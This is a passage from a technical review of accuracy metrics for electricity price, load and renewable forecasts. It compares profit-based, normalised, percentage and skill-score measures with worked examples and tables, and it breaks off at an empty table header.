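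The simulated battery held 1 MWh, lost about 10% of the energy in each full cycle and cost €25 per cycle to run. The study tested two kinds of trading rule. With unlimited bids, the trader picks the pair of hours with the highest forecast profit and accepts whatever prices the auction sets. With limit bids, the trader also sets a maximum buying price and a minimum selling price from the forecast distribution, and the exchange carries out both trades or neither. Under the strictest limits, the trader does not buy above the 75th percentile of the forecast or sell below the 25th. The table gives total five-year profits in Germany for six of the eleven models.

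| Model | MAE (€/MWh) | RMSE (€/MWh) | Profit, unlimited bids (€) | Profit, strictest limits (€) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 12.59 | 22.59 | 131,919 | 80,768 |
| TabPFN-TS-3 | 12.81 | 22.74 | 132,716 | 85,416 |
| DDNN-JSU | 14.58 | 24.96 | 130,434 | 86,123 |
| Mitra | 15.69 | 25.69 | 126,564 | 61,019 |
| Chronos-2 | 16.13 | 27.00 | 129,689 | 85,528 |
| Moirai-2 | 21.84 | 35.79 | 121,823 | 72,350 |

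With unlimited bids, the ranking by MAE was similar to the ranking by profit. Across all eleven models, the agreement between the two rankings, on the same scale as before, was 0.87 in Germany, 0.88 in Poland and 0.86 in Spain. The three TabPFN models had the lowest errors in every market, and one of them always earned the most. The main exception was Mitra, which had a lower MAE than Chronos-2 in Germany and Spain but earned less in both markets.

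This agreement is much stronger than Maciejowska and colleagues found, probably because the eleven models differ more from each other than their 192 variants of three model types do. A metric that separates good models from bad ones can still be of little use for choosing among the good ones.

The profits also varied much less than the errors. Moirai-2's MAE was 73% higher than TabPFN-3's, but its profit was only 8% lower. TabPFN-3's MAE was 14% lower than DDNN-JSU's, a large gain by the standards of this literature, but its profit was 1% higher.

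With the strictest limits, the agreement between MAE and profit fell to between 0.47 and 0.58. DDNN-JSU earned the most in all three markets, although it never had the lowest error on any metric, and TabPFN-3 dropped to fifth in Germany. Every model earned more in total with unlimited bids than with any of the limits, so this result doesn't make DDNN-JSU the best choice overall. The strictest limits suit a trader who wants to avoid large losses.

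Serafin and Nitka (2025), in *Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting*, found a sharper difference between error and profit rankings among similar models. They forecast prices in Germany, Spain and New England from 2021 to 2024 with seven methods. The methods all used the same kind of regression but differed in which past days they fitted it to and whether they averaged several forecasts. The paper's main method, ARHNN, fits the regression to the past days that most resemble the day ahead. Across the twelve combinations of market and year, ARHNN had the lowest RMSE in eleven and the highest total profit in none.

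Many of the profit gaps were small, so the results count less against RMSE than they seem to. Over the four German years, ARHNN earned 0.6% less than the most profitable method. Some comparisons also involved very few trades, because the simulated trader bought and sold only when the forecast margin was at least €50. In New England in 2021, each method traded on only 7 to 16 days, so one lucky day could change the ranking. These results are good evidence that a small reduction in RMSE doesn't reliably increase profit, but weak evidence about which of the seven methods a trader should use.

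### Peaks at the wrong hour

Error metrics can also count a single timing mistake in a household load forecast as two large errors, which forecasters call the double penalty. Suppose that a household uses 0.5 kilowatt-hours (kWh) in every hour of the day except from six to seven in the evening, when it uses 3.5 kWh. A forecast that gets everything right but puts the peak an hour late is 3 kWh too low from six to seven and 3 kWh too high from seven to eight. The table compares this forecast with two flat ones, which have no peak.

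| Forecast | MAE (kWh) | RMSE (kWh) | MAE if values may move by one hour (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct peak, one hour late | 0.250 | 0.87 | 0 |
| Flat at 0.625 (the daily average) | 0.240 | 0.60 | 0.240 |
| Flat at 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.61 | 0.125 |

Both flat forecasts have lower MAE and RMSE than the late one, but only the late one could help someone who wants to charge a battery before the evening peak.

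The last column shows the idea behind the measure that Haben, Ward and colleagues (2014) proposed in *A new error measure for forecasts*. Before scoring a forecast, the evaluator may rearrange its values in time, moving each by at most w steps. The score is the lowest error that any allowed rearrangement achieves, so with w at zero it is the ordinary error. To stress missed peaks, Haben and colleagues raise each error to the fourth power, add them up and take the fourth root. They call the result the adjusted p-norm error, with p equal to 4 here.

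They tested it on half-hourly data from 600 British households, with w set to three, so that a value could move by up to an hour and a half. For each household they compared a flat forecast with two others, one that repeated the previous week and one that averaged earlier weeks after aligning their peaks. The averaging forecast beat the flat one in 360 households on the ordinary error, and in another 208 when shifts were allowed. The forecast that repeated the previous week beat the flat one in 105 households on the ordinary error, and in another 270 when shifts were allowed.

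So the choice of error measure changes which forecast ranks higher in a large share of households. It is harder to say whether the new ranking is better, because Haben and colleagues decided in advance which forecasts were more useful and did not measure any savings from using them.

The measure has other drawbacks, several of which its developers acknowledge. The choice of w is subjective, and raising it can only lower the error. With a large w, a forecast that is badly wrong about the time of the peak can get a good score. In one volatile household, the matched values had moved about as far as they would have in a random assignment, which suggests that the measure was pairing unrelated spikes. Rearranging never helps a flat forecast, so the adjustment favours spiky ones. It also treats early and late peaks alike, although a peak forecast too late is worse for a battery that has to be charged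 beforehand.

*Permutation-Based Residential Short-term Load Forecasting* examined the choice of settings for household energy management. According to the 2021 review by Haben and colleagues, the best settings depend on what the household wants to optimise. Later researchers have mostly used the permutation-based error measure as a supplement to other metrics. *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Short-Term Household Electricity Load Forecasting* (2024) reports it with a one-hour limit but ranks the models by MAE.

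### The case for general-purpose metrics

One reason so few papers match the metric to the cost is that a forecast often has many users, and no single cost function fits them all. Maciejowska and colleagues point out that firms often buy forecasts from outside suppliers, and that their generation, trading and risk departments use the same forecasts for different decisions.

Another reason is that the costs are often unknown. Koponen and colleagues say that accurately calculating a forecast's benefits is often infeasible. *Forecasting Electricity Prices* (2022), a review of the field, notes that researchers have not agreed on a standard procedure for economic evaluation.

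Profit also depends on the trading rule, and under some rules a worse forecast earns more. Hirsch and Ziel (2026), in *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices, Battery Trading Strategies*, show this for limit bids. Suppose that the price averages €50 in the buying hour and €100 in the selling hour, each with a standard deviation of €10, and that the two prices are independent and normally distributed. A forecaster who reports this distribution sets the buying limit at the 75th percentile and the selling limit at the 25th. Both bids succeed on 56% of days, and the average profit is about €33 per MWh, ignoring the battery's energy losses. A forecaster who wrongly reports a standard deviation of €20 sets a higher buying limit and a lower selling limit. Both bids then succeed on 83% of days, and the average profit rises to about €44 per MWh.

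This might partly explain why DDNN-JSU did so well under strict limits. In Germany, with much looser limits at the 90th and 10th percentiles, it completed more trades than TabPFN-3, as we would expect if its forecast distribution were wider.

Unlimited bids remove that flaw, but the profit still depends on the battery. For a battery that charges in one hour, only the cheapest and most expensive hours matter, so a forecast can be badly wrong about the other 22 and still earn the maximum. Hirsch and Ziel show that the same forecast can perform very poorly for a battery that needs two or four hours. They think it reasonable to assume that a forecast with good statistical scores will do well across a range of decisions, whereas profit from one battery doesn't guarantee this.

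Koponen and colleagues simulated home batteries for 500 Finnish customers and found that MAE and RMSE predicted the customers' savings almost equally well. This does not show that the choice between the metrics hardly matters to a user, because the researchers varied the forecasts by scaling one set of errors up or down for each customer. Scaling changes MAE and RMSE in exact proportion, so the test could not have shown a case in which the two metrics rank a customer's forecasts differently.

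Matching the error metric to a forecast's purpose works best when that purpose is stated explicitly. In *Forecasting for Battery Storage*, Singleton and Grindrod (2023) describe entering a competition that scored forecasts partly by how much a battery could reduce the evening peak. A weighted average combined with a simple linear regression scored very well when they used an error metric designed for that goal.

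## Percentage and normalised errors across systems and studies

Even a metric that fits a user's costs can only rank forecasts of the same series. MAE and RMSE are in the units of the data, so they grow with the size of the system. An MAE of 500 MW would be excellent for a country with an average load of 50,000 MW, where it is 1% of load, but would make a forecast useless for a city with an average load of 600 MW. To compare errors across systems, forecasters divide them by some measure of the system's size.

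This removes the units, but forecasters have not agreed on which measure of size to use.

### Four denominators for one error

Suppose a wind farm has an installed capacity of 500 MW and produces 125 MW on average. Over a year, its output ranges from 0 to 480 MW, with a standard deviation of 130 MW. A model forecasts this output with an RMSE of 50 MW. Each row of the table gives a normalised RMSE (NRMSE) for this model.

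| Denominator | Size (MW) | NRMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Installed capacity | 500 | 10% |
| Range (highest minus lowest output) | 480 | 10.4% |
| Standard deviation | 130 | 38% |
| Mean output | 125 | 40% |

Papers normalise errors by dividing them by the mean, range, standard deviation or capacity. *Forecasting solar power output in Ibadan* (2025) divides by the mean. In *NFISiS* (2025), a paper on renewable energy, NRMSE is RMSE divided by the range, while RMSE divided by the standard deviation is called the non-dimensional index error. Dividing by capacity is common for wind power. *Evaluation Metrics for Wind Power Forecasts* (2022), a review of more than 100 papers, uses the capacity operating at each moment, which matters if a wind farm expands during the test. When the capacity is unknown, *Weather-Informed Probabilistic Forecasting and Scenario Generation in Power Systems* (2024) divides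 by the highest output in the first year of training data.

Capacity is known in advance and doesn't depend on the test period, while the mean relates the error to the energy that the farm sells. A second 500 MW farm on a windier site, with a mean output of 200 MW and the same RMSE of 50 MW, would also have an error of 10% of capacity, but only 25% of mean output. The range is the least stable denominator because it depends only on the highest and lowest hours. If prices lie between €0 and €200 all year except for one hour at €1,000, that hour makes the range five times as large.

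Dividing every model's error by the same number doesn't change how the models rank on a test, but it does change how large an improvement looks. If a new model cuts the wind farm's RMSE from 50 MW to 45 MW, the NRMSE falls by one percentage point when normalised by capacity and by four when normalised by the mean. The relative reduction is 10% in both cases, so it is the safer figure to quote.

Fixed grades for accuracy are risky for the same reason. The Ibadan paper includes a scale on which an NRMSE below 10% is excellent, 10% to 20% is good, 20% to 30% is fair and anything higher is poor. The scale assumes that the error is divided by the mean, and the wind farm's forecasts are poor by that measure. The same forecasts would be on the line between excellent and good if a reader applied the scale to the error divided by capacity.

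For solar power, the result also depends on whether the evaluator includes night hours. *Model Estimation for Solar Generation Forecasting using Cloud Cover Data* (2019) calculates errors only over periods when both the forecast and the measured power are above zero, and gives RMSE relative to both mean and nominal power. Suppose a 100 MW solar plant averages 30 MW in daylight, and a model's daylight forecasts have an RMSE of 10 MW and an MAE of 7 MW. Half of all hours are dark, and the model correctly forecasts zero for them.

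| Error | Daylight only | All hours |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE ÷ capacity | 10% | 7.1% |
| RMSE ÷ mean output | 33% | 47% |
| MAE ÷ capacity | 7% | 3.5% |
| MAE ÷ mean output | 23% | 23% |

Adding the night hours, which are easy to forecast, reduces the RMSE by a factor of √2 but halves the mean output. The model therefore looks better when the RMSE is normalised by capacity and worse when it is normalised by mean output.

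The last row of the table is a weighted percentage error. Its formula is:

WAPE = 100% × Σ |y − f| / Σ |y|

Weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE) equals MAE divided by the mean of the actual values when those values are all positive. *Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting* (2013) lists the same quantity under the names MAD/mean ratio and weighted MAPE. Unlike MAPE, WAPE adds up all the errors before dividing, so one cheap hour can't dominate it. In the earlier four-hour price example, model B's single miss in the cheap hour gave it a MAPE of 37.5% but a WAPE of 9.4%.

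WAPE ranks models on one series exactly as MAE does. Over several series, the result depends on how the evaluator combines them. If a model has a 1% error on a country with a load of 50,000 MW and a 10% error on a town with a load of 50 MW, the plain average is 5.5%, but the WAPE over both is about 1%. The plain average gives both errors equal weight, whereas WAPE weights them by load, so the town barely affects it.

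### One name, several formulas

A metric's name often doesn't show which formula the researchers used. *What drives the accuracy of PV output forecasts?* (Nguyen and Müsgens, 2021) reviewed 180 papers on the output of solar panels (photovoltaics, or PV) and found nine formulas for three metrics (NRMSE, normalised MAE and MAPE). One version of "MAPE" divides each error by installed capacity, which makes it identical to a normalised MAE. If a 100 MW plant produces 4 MW and the forecast was 8 MW, the ordinary percentage error is 100%, and the capacity version is 4%. Only 66 of the 180 papers gave enough usable information to be included in the analysis, and unexplained normalisation was one reason for leaving papers out.

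Units also make errors hard to compare. *Evaluation of Wind Power Forecasts* (Messner, Pinson and colleagues, 2020) reports its wind power models' scores as percentages of nominal capacity. One model has an MAE of 14.27 and a mean squared error of 3.46, but the mean squared error is a percentage of capacity squared, so the RMSE is about 18.6% of capacity.

Some papers also report MAPE as a fraction. The formula in NFISiS has no factor of 100, so an error of 5% appears as 0.05. Kyryk and Shatalov (2025), in *Load Forecasting in Electrical Grids*, list published MAPEs to compare methods. Their values for recurrent neural networks run from 0.0535 to 22, and the lowest may be a fraction. A MAPE of 0.0535% would be about a twentieth of that of a good national forecast, whereas 5.35% would be ordinary. Kyryk and Shatalov do warn that the data sets differ too much for easy interpretation.

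The symmetric MAPE (sMAPE) has at least four versions. Lago and colleagues and *Revisiting Day-ahead Electricity Price* (2024) use the standard one. Hornek and colleagues leave out the factor of 2. The original version, from the M3 forecasting competition, had no absolute values in the denominator because, according to Hewamalage and colleagues, every series there was positive. *Improving the Accuracy of Global Forecasting Models using Time Series Data Augmentation* (2020) uses a fourth version for electricity consumption, which adds 0.1 to the denominator and sets its minimum at 0.6. The table applies all four to single forecasts.

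| Actual value, forecast | Standard | No factor of 2 | No absolute values | Minimum denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 30 | 40% | 20% | 40% | 39.9% |
| −10, −12 | 18.2% | 9.1% | −18.2% | 18.1% |
| 0.1, 0.3 | 100% | 50% | 100% | 66.7% |

With negative prices, the M3 version can give a negative error, so a bad forecast could lower a model's average. The version with a minimum denominator avoids huge errors near zero, but its result depends on the units. If the last row is a household's load in kilowatt-hours, converting the values to watt-hours (100 and 300) raises the error from 66.7% to almost 100%.

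Scores for whole distributions have the same problem. The standard one is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For every possible price z, it compares the forecast probability F(z) that the price will be z or lower with the outcome, which is 0 if the actual price x was above z and 1 otherwise. It then squares the differences and adds them up over all z:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{x ≤ z})² dz

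Researchers usually approximate the integral in the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) with pinball scores. A pinball score measures the error of one forecast quantile, such as the 90th percentile. For the quantile at level q, it is the difference between the price and the quantile, multiplied by q if the price is higher and by 1 − q if the price is lower. The CRPS is about twice the average pinball score over many evenly spaced levels.

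Some studies of electricity prices report the average pinball score without doubling it and still call it CRPS, according to *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage*. Suppose a forecaster is certain that the price will be €50 and it turns out to be €60. The CRPS is €10, the same as the absolute error. All the forecast percentiles are €50, so the pinball scores run from €0.10 to €9.90 and average €5.

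Halving the score can reverse a comparison. On German prices, the foundation model TabPFN-3 has a CRPS of €9.15 and the neural network DDNN-JSU has a CRPS of €10.70, which is 17% worse. The 2023 paper that introduced this type of network reports the halved score. By that convention DDNN-JSU would score €5.35, and a reader who compared this with €9.15 would wrongly conclude that it was 42% better than TabPFN-3.

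The problem is easy to solve when researchers state their formulas. *State Transport Routing for Short-horizon Adaptation in Multi-horizon Photovoltaic Forecasting* (2026) tests solar forecasts on four data sets. Errors are relative to capacity in two, to the publisher's own scale in the third and to the standard deviation of the training data in the fourth. The paper explains each scaling and compares models only within a data set. It also warns that a score of 86.517% on the fourth does not mean forecasts were 86.5% accurate relative to plant capacity.

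### Why larger groups have smaller percentage errors

Agreeing on one formula still wouldn't make percentage errors comparable, because small groups of customers are harder to forecast than large ones.

Much of the unpredictable part of a household's consumption is unrelated to what other households do, so forecast errors partly cancel when households are added together. If the errors of N similar households are independent, the typical error of the total grows in proportion to √N while the load grows in proportion to N. The relative error then falls in proportion to 1/√N, so 100 households would have a tenth of the relative error of one. Errors that all households share, for example because a day is unexpectedly hot, do not cancel, which limits how far the relative error can fall.

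Sevlian and Rajagopal (2017), in *A Scaling Law for Short Term Load Forecasting*, measured this with a year of hourly data from more than 180,000 customers of Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian utility. They formed random groups of households in 56 sizes, from one household to 100,000, with 50 groups of each size, and forecast every group's load. Their measure was the coefficient of variation (CV), which is RMSE divided by mean load. They call the plot of CV against group size an aggregation error curve and fit it with this formula:

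CV(W) = √(α₀ / Wᵖ + α₁)

W is the group's average hourly consumption in kilowatt-hours (kWh). The first term is the part of the error that cancels, and α₁ is the floor. In theory the exponent p is 1, but slightly lower values fitted the data better. The simplest model predicted each hour's consumption from the hour before and the same hour a day earlier. Its fitted values were 53.8 for √α₀, 2.13 for √α₁ and 0.89 for p, which give the following errors.

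| Average hourly load | Approximate number of homes | CV, one hour ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kWh | 1 | 54% |
| 100 kWh | 95 | 7.3% |
| 1,000 kWh | 950 | 3.3% |
| 10,000 kWh | 9,500 | 2.3% |
| 100,000 kWh | 95,000 | 2.2% |

The same method therefore has an error of 54% or 2%, depending on how many homes it forecasts. Sevlian and Rajagopal put the critical load, beyond which adding customers hardly reduces the relative error, at about 2,200 kWh for this model. The rounded values they print imply a figure closer to 1,400 kWh.

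A model with a 3% error on national load is therefore not necessarily better than a model with a 30% error on households. Suppose both figures are MAPEs for one-hour-ahead forecasts. When Sevlian and Rajagopal fitted their formula to MAPE, the simplest model had an error of about 45% for a single average home and about 1.5% for very large groups. The household model's error is a third lower than the simplest model's, while the national model's error is twice as high. However, the fitted curve comes from one utility in 2010 and 2011, and it varies by region. For single homes, the simplest model's CV was about a third higher on the Californian coast than inland.

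Veit, Goebel and colleagues (2014), in *Household Electricity Demand Forecasting*, found an even larger gap when they applied the same methods to data from a house in Germany and a house in the United States. The average MAPE was about 30% for the German house and about 85% for the American one. The German house's demand was flat for long stretches, with 70% of the power readings between 25 and 30 watts, while the American house's demand fluctuated more often and more strongly.

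Group size also affects how well a test can distinguish between models. Sevlian and Rajagopal fitted five hour-ahead models, including a neural network and a support vector regression. For a single home, the models' CVs all fell between about 53% and 56%. For very large groups, the error floors ranged from 1.19% to 2.13%, so the worst model's error was nearly twice the best model's. Sevlian and Rajagopal suggest, in what they call a somewhat controversial remark, that most methods for very small groups merely fit random noise.

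### A regression on 421 published models

A meta-regression is meant to account for differences between studies. It treats each published result as one data point and estimates how the error depends on features of the study. Hopf and colleagues did this for the 421 load forecasting models mentioned earlier. They took 45 of their 59 studies from four earlier reviews and found the other 14 with their own search.

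The review compared studies by MAPE because MAE and RMSE depend on the size of the system. NRMSE was the preferred measure, since MAPE depends so heavily on actual consumption, but too few studies reported NRMSE. The 421 MAPEs averaged 16%, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points.

Their main regressions include a separate intercept for each study, which absorbs whatever all the models in that study share, such as the data, the test period and the researchers' habits. Only studies that test both household and system forecasts therefore help to estimate how the two differ. The regressions also give more weight to studies with more data.

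The clearest result is that MAPE is 25.16 percentage points higher for individual buildings than for whole power systems (standard error 4.16, approximate 95% confidence interval 17 to 33). Groups of customers and substations did not differ significantly from whole systems. This fits Sevlian and Rajagopal's curve, where most of the improvement from aggregation comes from the first few hundred homes, although MAPE itself may account for part of the gap.

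Hopf and colleagues found no significant effect of forecast horizon, but their estimate is too imprecise to show that horizon doesn't matter, as their abstract claims. It compares 308 day-ahead models with 64 models that forecast up to an hour ahead. Day-ahead MAPE was 0.63 percentage points higher, with a standard error of 5.36, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 points lower to 11 points higher. National forecasts often have errors of 1% to 3%, so day-ahead errors several times larger than hour-ahead errors would still fall within this interval.

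Comparisons within single studies suggest that error does rise with forecast horizon. Kyryk and Shatalov list a 2020 study in which three models had MAPEs of 1.52%, 3.05% and 3.44% one step ahead, and 4.79%, 5.33% and 6.86% over a 24-hour horizon. The errors rose by between 2 and 3.5 percentage points. To detect a difference of 3 points reliably, the regression would have needed a standard error of about 1.1, a fifth of the actual one.

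Hopf and colleagues also ran the regression with the horizon in half-hour steps. The estimated increase was 0.01 points per step, with a standard error of 0.05. Over the 46 steps between one hour and 24 hours ahead, the estimate is consistent with anything from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 5. They suggest that the choice of algorithm may have hidden the effect. Another likely reason for the unclear result is that the regression assumes a longer horizon adds the same number of points everywhere. A longer horizon may instead multiply the error, which would add a few points for a country and many for a household.

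Nguyen and Müsgens (2021) analysed 1,136 published errors of solar forecasts. Day-ahead errors were 6.15 points higher than errors less than an hour ahead when the regression included only tests of at least a year. When it included tests of every length, the difference was 0.41 points and not significant. The regression pooled errors with different denominators, so the size of the difference is hard to interpret. Their 2022 paper, *A Meta-Analysis of Solar Forecasting Based on Skill Score*, avoided this problem by using errors relative to a reference forecast, and found that horizon mattered more than any other factor.

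Hopf and colleagues state in their abstract that data set size had no significant effect, but in their results section they report statistically significant, though very small, effects for the number of days and the number of meters or households. The number of meters or households explained 0.8% of the variation in MAPE, and the number of days explained almost none. For the number of days, they report an F statistic of 0.39 with a p-value below 0.001, which is puzzling because an F statistic of that size would normally go with a p-value above 0.5.

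Neither version shows that more training data is useless. The number of days covers training and test data together, so a study with three years of training and one month of testing could count almost the same as a study with one year of training and two of testing. These regressions also have no study intercepts and don't control for grid level. If studies with many meters mostly forecast individual homes, for example, their high errors could mask any benefit of the extra data.

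The paper estimates that, compared with ordinary regressions, long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), a kind of recurrent neural network, had a MAPE about 16 percentage points lower overall and 28 points lower for individual homes. Other neural networks with several hidden layers had a MAPE about 8 points lower for groups of customers but 5 points higher for whole systems, so a ranking of algorithms at one level of the grid is poor evidence for their ranking at another. Only one study in the sample used LSTMs for a whole system, so the paper's regression could not estimate their effect there.

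The study intercepts make these comparisons fairer than a list of published MAPEs, but they can't correct for researchers who tune their own model more carefully than its rivals. That would favour whichever model type was popular as the new method. The figures for individual homes contrast with the near-identical errors that Sevlian and Rajagopal found for their five models, none of which was an LSTM.

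The regression also leaves out the models' inputs, such as weather forecasts, and doesn't account for several studies using the same data. Its sample contains no transformers, the type of network behind most of today's foundation models. A forecaster can use the regression to judge roughly what error to expect at each level of the grid and to pick a few types of model to try, but still has to test them on the series to be forecast to choose between them.

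## Skill scores and the choice of reference forecast

Dividing an error by mean load or installed capacity removes the units, but it doesn't account for how hard the series is to forecast. An MAE of €6 per MWh is good in a market where using last week's prices as the forecast gives an MAE of €10, and poor in one where it gives €5. Many forecasters therefore divide a model's error by that of a reference forecast, and the result depends on which reference they pick.

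### The reference forecasts in use

To forecast the 8 am price on a Monday, the daily reference repeats Sunday's 8 am price and the weekly reference repeats the previous Monday's. Lago and colleagues also list a mix that uses the price from a week earlier for Saturday, Sunday and Monday, and the previous day's price for the other days. The reasoning is that a Wednesday resembles the Tuesday before it, but a Monday doesn't resemble a Sunday.

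Forecasters of weather, wind and sunshine mostly use two reference forecasts, persistence and climatology. Persistence assumes that the latest measurement will continue. Climatology forecasts a historical average, such as the average for that time of day and season. A blend is a weighted average of two references.

Which reference is hardest to beat depends on the target. Genov and colleagues score a daily reference and a climatology as well as the weekly reference. The table shows the errors of the daily reference, the climatology and Chronos-2 in October and early November 2026, relative to the weekly reference. Chronos-2 is a foundation model that was given weather forecasts here. The last two columns give its percentage gain over the weekly reference and over the best of the three references.

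| Target | Daily reference | Climatology | Chronos-2 | Gain over weekly | Gain over best reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.476 | 1.170 | 0.228 | 77% | 52% |
| Wind | 0.632 | 0.628 | 0.184 | 82% | 71% |
| Solar | 0.955 | 0.867 | 0.367 | 63% | 58% |
| Load | 1.908 | 1.844 | 0.637 | 36% | 36% |

Genov and colleagues acknowledge that the weekly reference is weak for wind and solar. In this period it was weakest for prices, where using yesterday's values as the forecast gave less than half the error. For load it was by far the strongest of the three. These results cover one autumn month, so the order could differ in another season.

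### Skill score, rMAE and MASE

The skill score is the share of the reference's error that a model removes:

Skill score = 1 − (model's error ÷ reference's error)

A skill score of 0 means that the model has the same error as the reference, 1 means a perfect forecast, and a negative score means that the model is worse than the reference. The score can be calculated with any error metric, and the choice of metric changes the result. If a model's RMSE is 10% lower than the reference's, its skill score is 0.10 on RMSE but 0.19 on mean squared error, because 0.9² is 0.81.

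The relative MAE (rMAE) is the ratio inside that formula, with MAE as the metric and both errors measured on the same test period:

rMAE = MAE of the model on the test period ÷ MAE of the reference on the test period

The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) has the same numerator, but its denominator comes from the training history:

MASE = MAE of the model on the test period ÷ MAE of a naive forecast on the training history

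Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed MASE because percentage errors can be infinite and because a ratio like rMAE needs several forecasts of the same series. With only one or two forecasts, the reference may be exactly right, which makes the denominator zero. MASE instead divides by the error of a naive forecast over the training data, which is unlikely to be zero when the training history is long. This is a good reason to use MASE for short monthly sales series, but it matters less for electricity, where a test usually has thousands of forecasts per series.

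Lago and colleagues object to MASE for electricity prices, mainly because models with different training histories get different denominators. Suppose a forecast that repeats last week's prices was off by €20 on average over the past four years, including some spikes, and by €8 over the past eight weeks. Model X trains on the four years and has a test MAE of €5. Model Y trains on the eight weeks and has a test MAE of €4. X's MASE is 0.25 and Y's is 0.50, so X looks twice as good although its errors are 25% larger. An average of the two models' forecasts has no MASE, because it has no single training history.

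An evaluator can fix this by scaling every model's error with the same stretch of past data, whatever each model trained on. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) do so in *fev-bench*, a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks.

MASE can mislead when prices change regime, because it divides a model's test error by the reference's error on the training data. Suppose the weekly reference misses by €6 in calm years and by €24 in a crisis, and a model always halves that error. If the training data is calm and the test falls in the crisis, the model's MAE is €12 and its MASE is 2.0, which makes it look worse than the reference. If the crisis comes first, its MAE is €3 and its MASE is 0.125. Its rMAE is 0.5 in both cases, because rMAE divides by the reference's error on the test data.

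The lead time can also inflate MASE. The original version divides by the errors of one-step-ahead forecasts, so a day-ahead forecast can have a MASE above 1 and still beat every simple day-ahead forecast.

### Why the reference cannot change a ranking on one series

Let M₁ and M₂ be the MAEs of two models on the same series and test period, and let R be the MAE of the reference forecast there. The models' rMAEs are M₁/R and M₂/R. Since R is positive and the same for both, the model with the lower MAE also has the lower rMAE. Choosing a different reference changes R but not the order of the models. Lago and colleagues give this as one reason not to worry much about which reference the field adopts.

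The proof holds only if both models forecast the same days. If one of them has no forecasts for a difficult week, the two ratios have different denominators.

As with normalised errors, the denominator affects how large the gap between models looks. If two models have MAEs of €5.00 and €4.50, their skill scores are 50% and 55% against a reference with an MAE of €10, but 17% and 25% against a reference with an MAE of €6. In the second case, someone could describe the better model as having 50% more skill.

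### Why it can change a ranking over several series

The proof no longer applies when a study averages the ratios over several series, as most do. Suppose model 1 has MAEs of 10 and 6 on two series, and model 2 has MAEs of 12 and 4.

| Reference's MAEs | Model 1's ratios | Model 2's ratios | Model 1's average | Model 2's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 10 | 0.50 and 0.60 | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.55 | **0.50** |
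| 12 and 20 | 0.83 and 0.30 | 1.00 and 0.20 | **0.57** | 0.60 |

Model 2 wins with the first reference and model 1 wins with the second, although neither model's forecasts have changed. Model 2's error is 2 higher than model 1's on the first series and 2 lower on the second. Averaging the ratios divides each difference by the reference's error, so a difference counts for more on the series where the reference's error is smaller. Model 2 therefore wins here whenever the reference's error is larger on the first series than on the second.

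Davydenko and Fildes (2016), in *Forecast Error Measures*, point out that the ordinary average of error ratios also favours the reference. If a model halves the reference's error on one series and doubles it on another, the ratios are 0.5 and 2, and their average of 1.25 makes the reference look better. If the model is used as the reference instead, the average is still 1.25, so the model now looks better.

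The geometric mean removes both problems. For two series it is the square root of the product of the ratios, which separates into a part for the model and a part for the reference:

√(M₁/R₁ × M₂/R₂) = √(M₁ × M₂) ÷ √(R₁ × R₂)

Here M₁ and M₂ are one model's MAEs on the two series, and R₁ and R₂ are the reference's. The denominator is the same for every model, so it cancels from any comparison, as R did before. The numerator is √60 (7.75) for model 1 and √48 (6.93) for model 2, so model 2's score is 10.6% lower with either reference. The geometric mean of 0.5 and 2 is 1, which is a tie.

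Using the geometric mean makes the ranking independent of the reference, but it doesn't make model 2 better for every user. If both series are in the same units, each model's errors add up to 16. Model 2 ranks higher under the geometric mean because cutting an error from 6 to 4 is a larger proportional change than raising one from 10 to 12. Genov and colleagues, who use the geometric mean in their tables, note that giving every series equal weight measures performance across forecasting problems but ignores which series account for most of the energy.

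The geometric mean is also sensitive to ratios near zero, since a single ratio of 0.0001 can outweigh many ordinary ones. Shchur and colleagues therefore limit each ratio to between 0.01 and 100. The independence from the reference then holds only while no ratio reaches a limit. This independence also fails when a model crashes on a task, because their benchmark gives the model the reference's error there, and a stronger reference would improve its score.

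### Adding up errors before dividing

The same issue arises within one series when an evaluator divides the model's error by the reference's error separately for each day. The reference might miss by €20 on an ordinary day but by only €1 on a calm day when prices happen to match last week's.

| | Ordinary day | Calm day | Ratio of summed errors | Mean of daily ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | €20 | €1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
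| Model A | €5 | €4 | **0.43** | 2.13 |
| Model B | €8 | €2 | 0.48 | **1.20** |

If we divide each model's summed errors by the reference's summed errors, both models have at most half the reference's error, and A is ahead. Averaging the daily ratios instead makes both models look worse than the reference and puts B ahead, because A's ratio of 4 on the calm day dominates its average. EnergyBench uses the ratio of summed errors for this reason.

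Skill scores computed from few forecasts are also biased. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, considers a model and a reference that are equally accurate and have independent, normally distributed errors. The true skill score is 0, but the expected skill score on mean squared error over N forecasts is −2/(N − 2), or −25% for 10 forecasts and −2% for 100. The bias arises because an unusually small reference error raises the ratio of the model's error to the reference's by more than an unusually large one lowers it.

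### One set of forecasts and several references

*How Seasonal Reference Choice Changes the Apparent Gains of Chronos Models* (November 2026) measured how much the choice of reference matters for load forecasts. It kept the forecasts from two foundation models, Chronos-Bolt and Chronos-2, fixed and changed only the reference.

The eight hourly series came from three zones of the Moroccan city of Tetouan, three Portuguese meters, the Australian state of Victoria and one household in Sceaux, France. The study tested both models on each series in up to four quarters of one year, with forecasts 24 and 168 hours ahead. Gaps in the household's data ruled out two quarters, which left 30 cases at each horizon, or 60 in all. Neither model received weather data or further training.

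In each case, the study used the weekly reference and a second reference chosen for having the lowest MAE on the 42 days of validation data. The candidates for the second were the daily reference, the weekly reference, the weekday mix and a blend of daily and weekly values. A win counted as clear only if a 95% interval for the difference in error, calculated in two ways to allow for overlapping forecasts, favoured the model both times.

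| Hours ahead | Model | Clear wins over weekly | Clear wins over selected | Median gain over weekly | Median gain over selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
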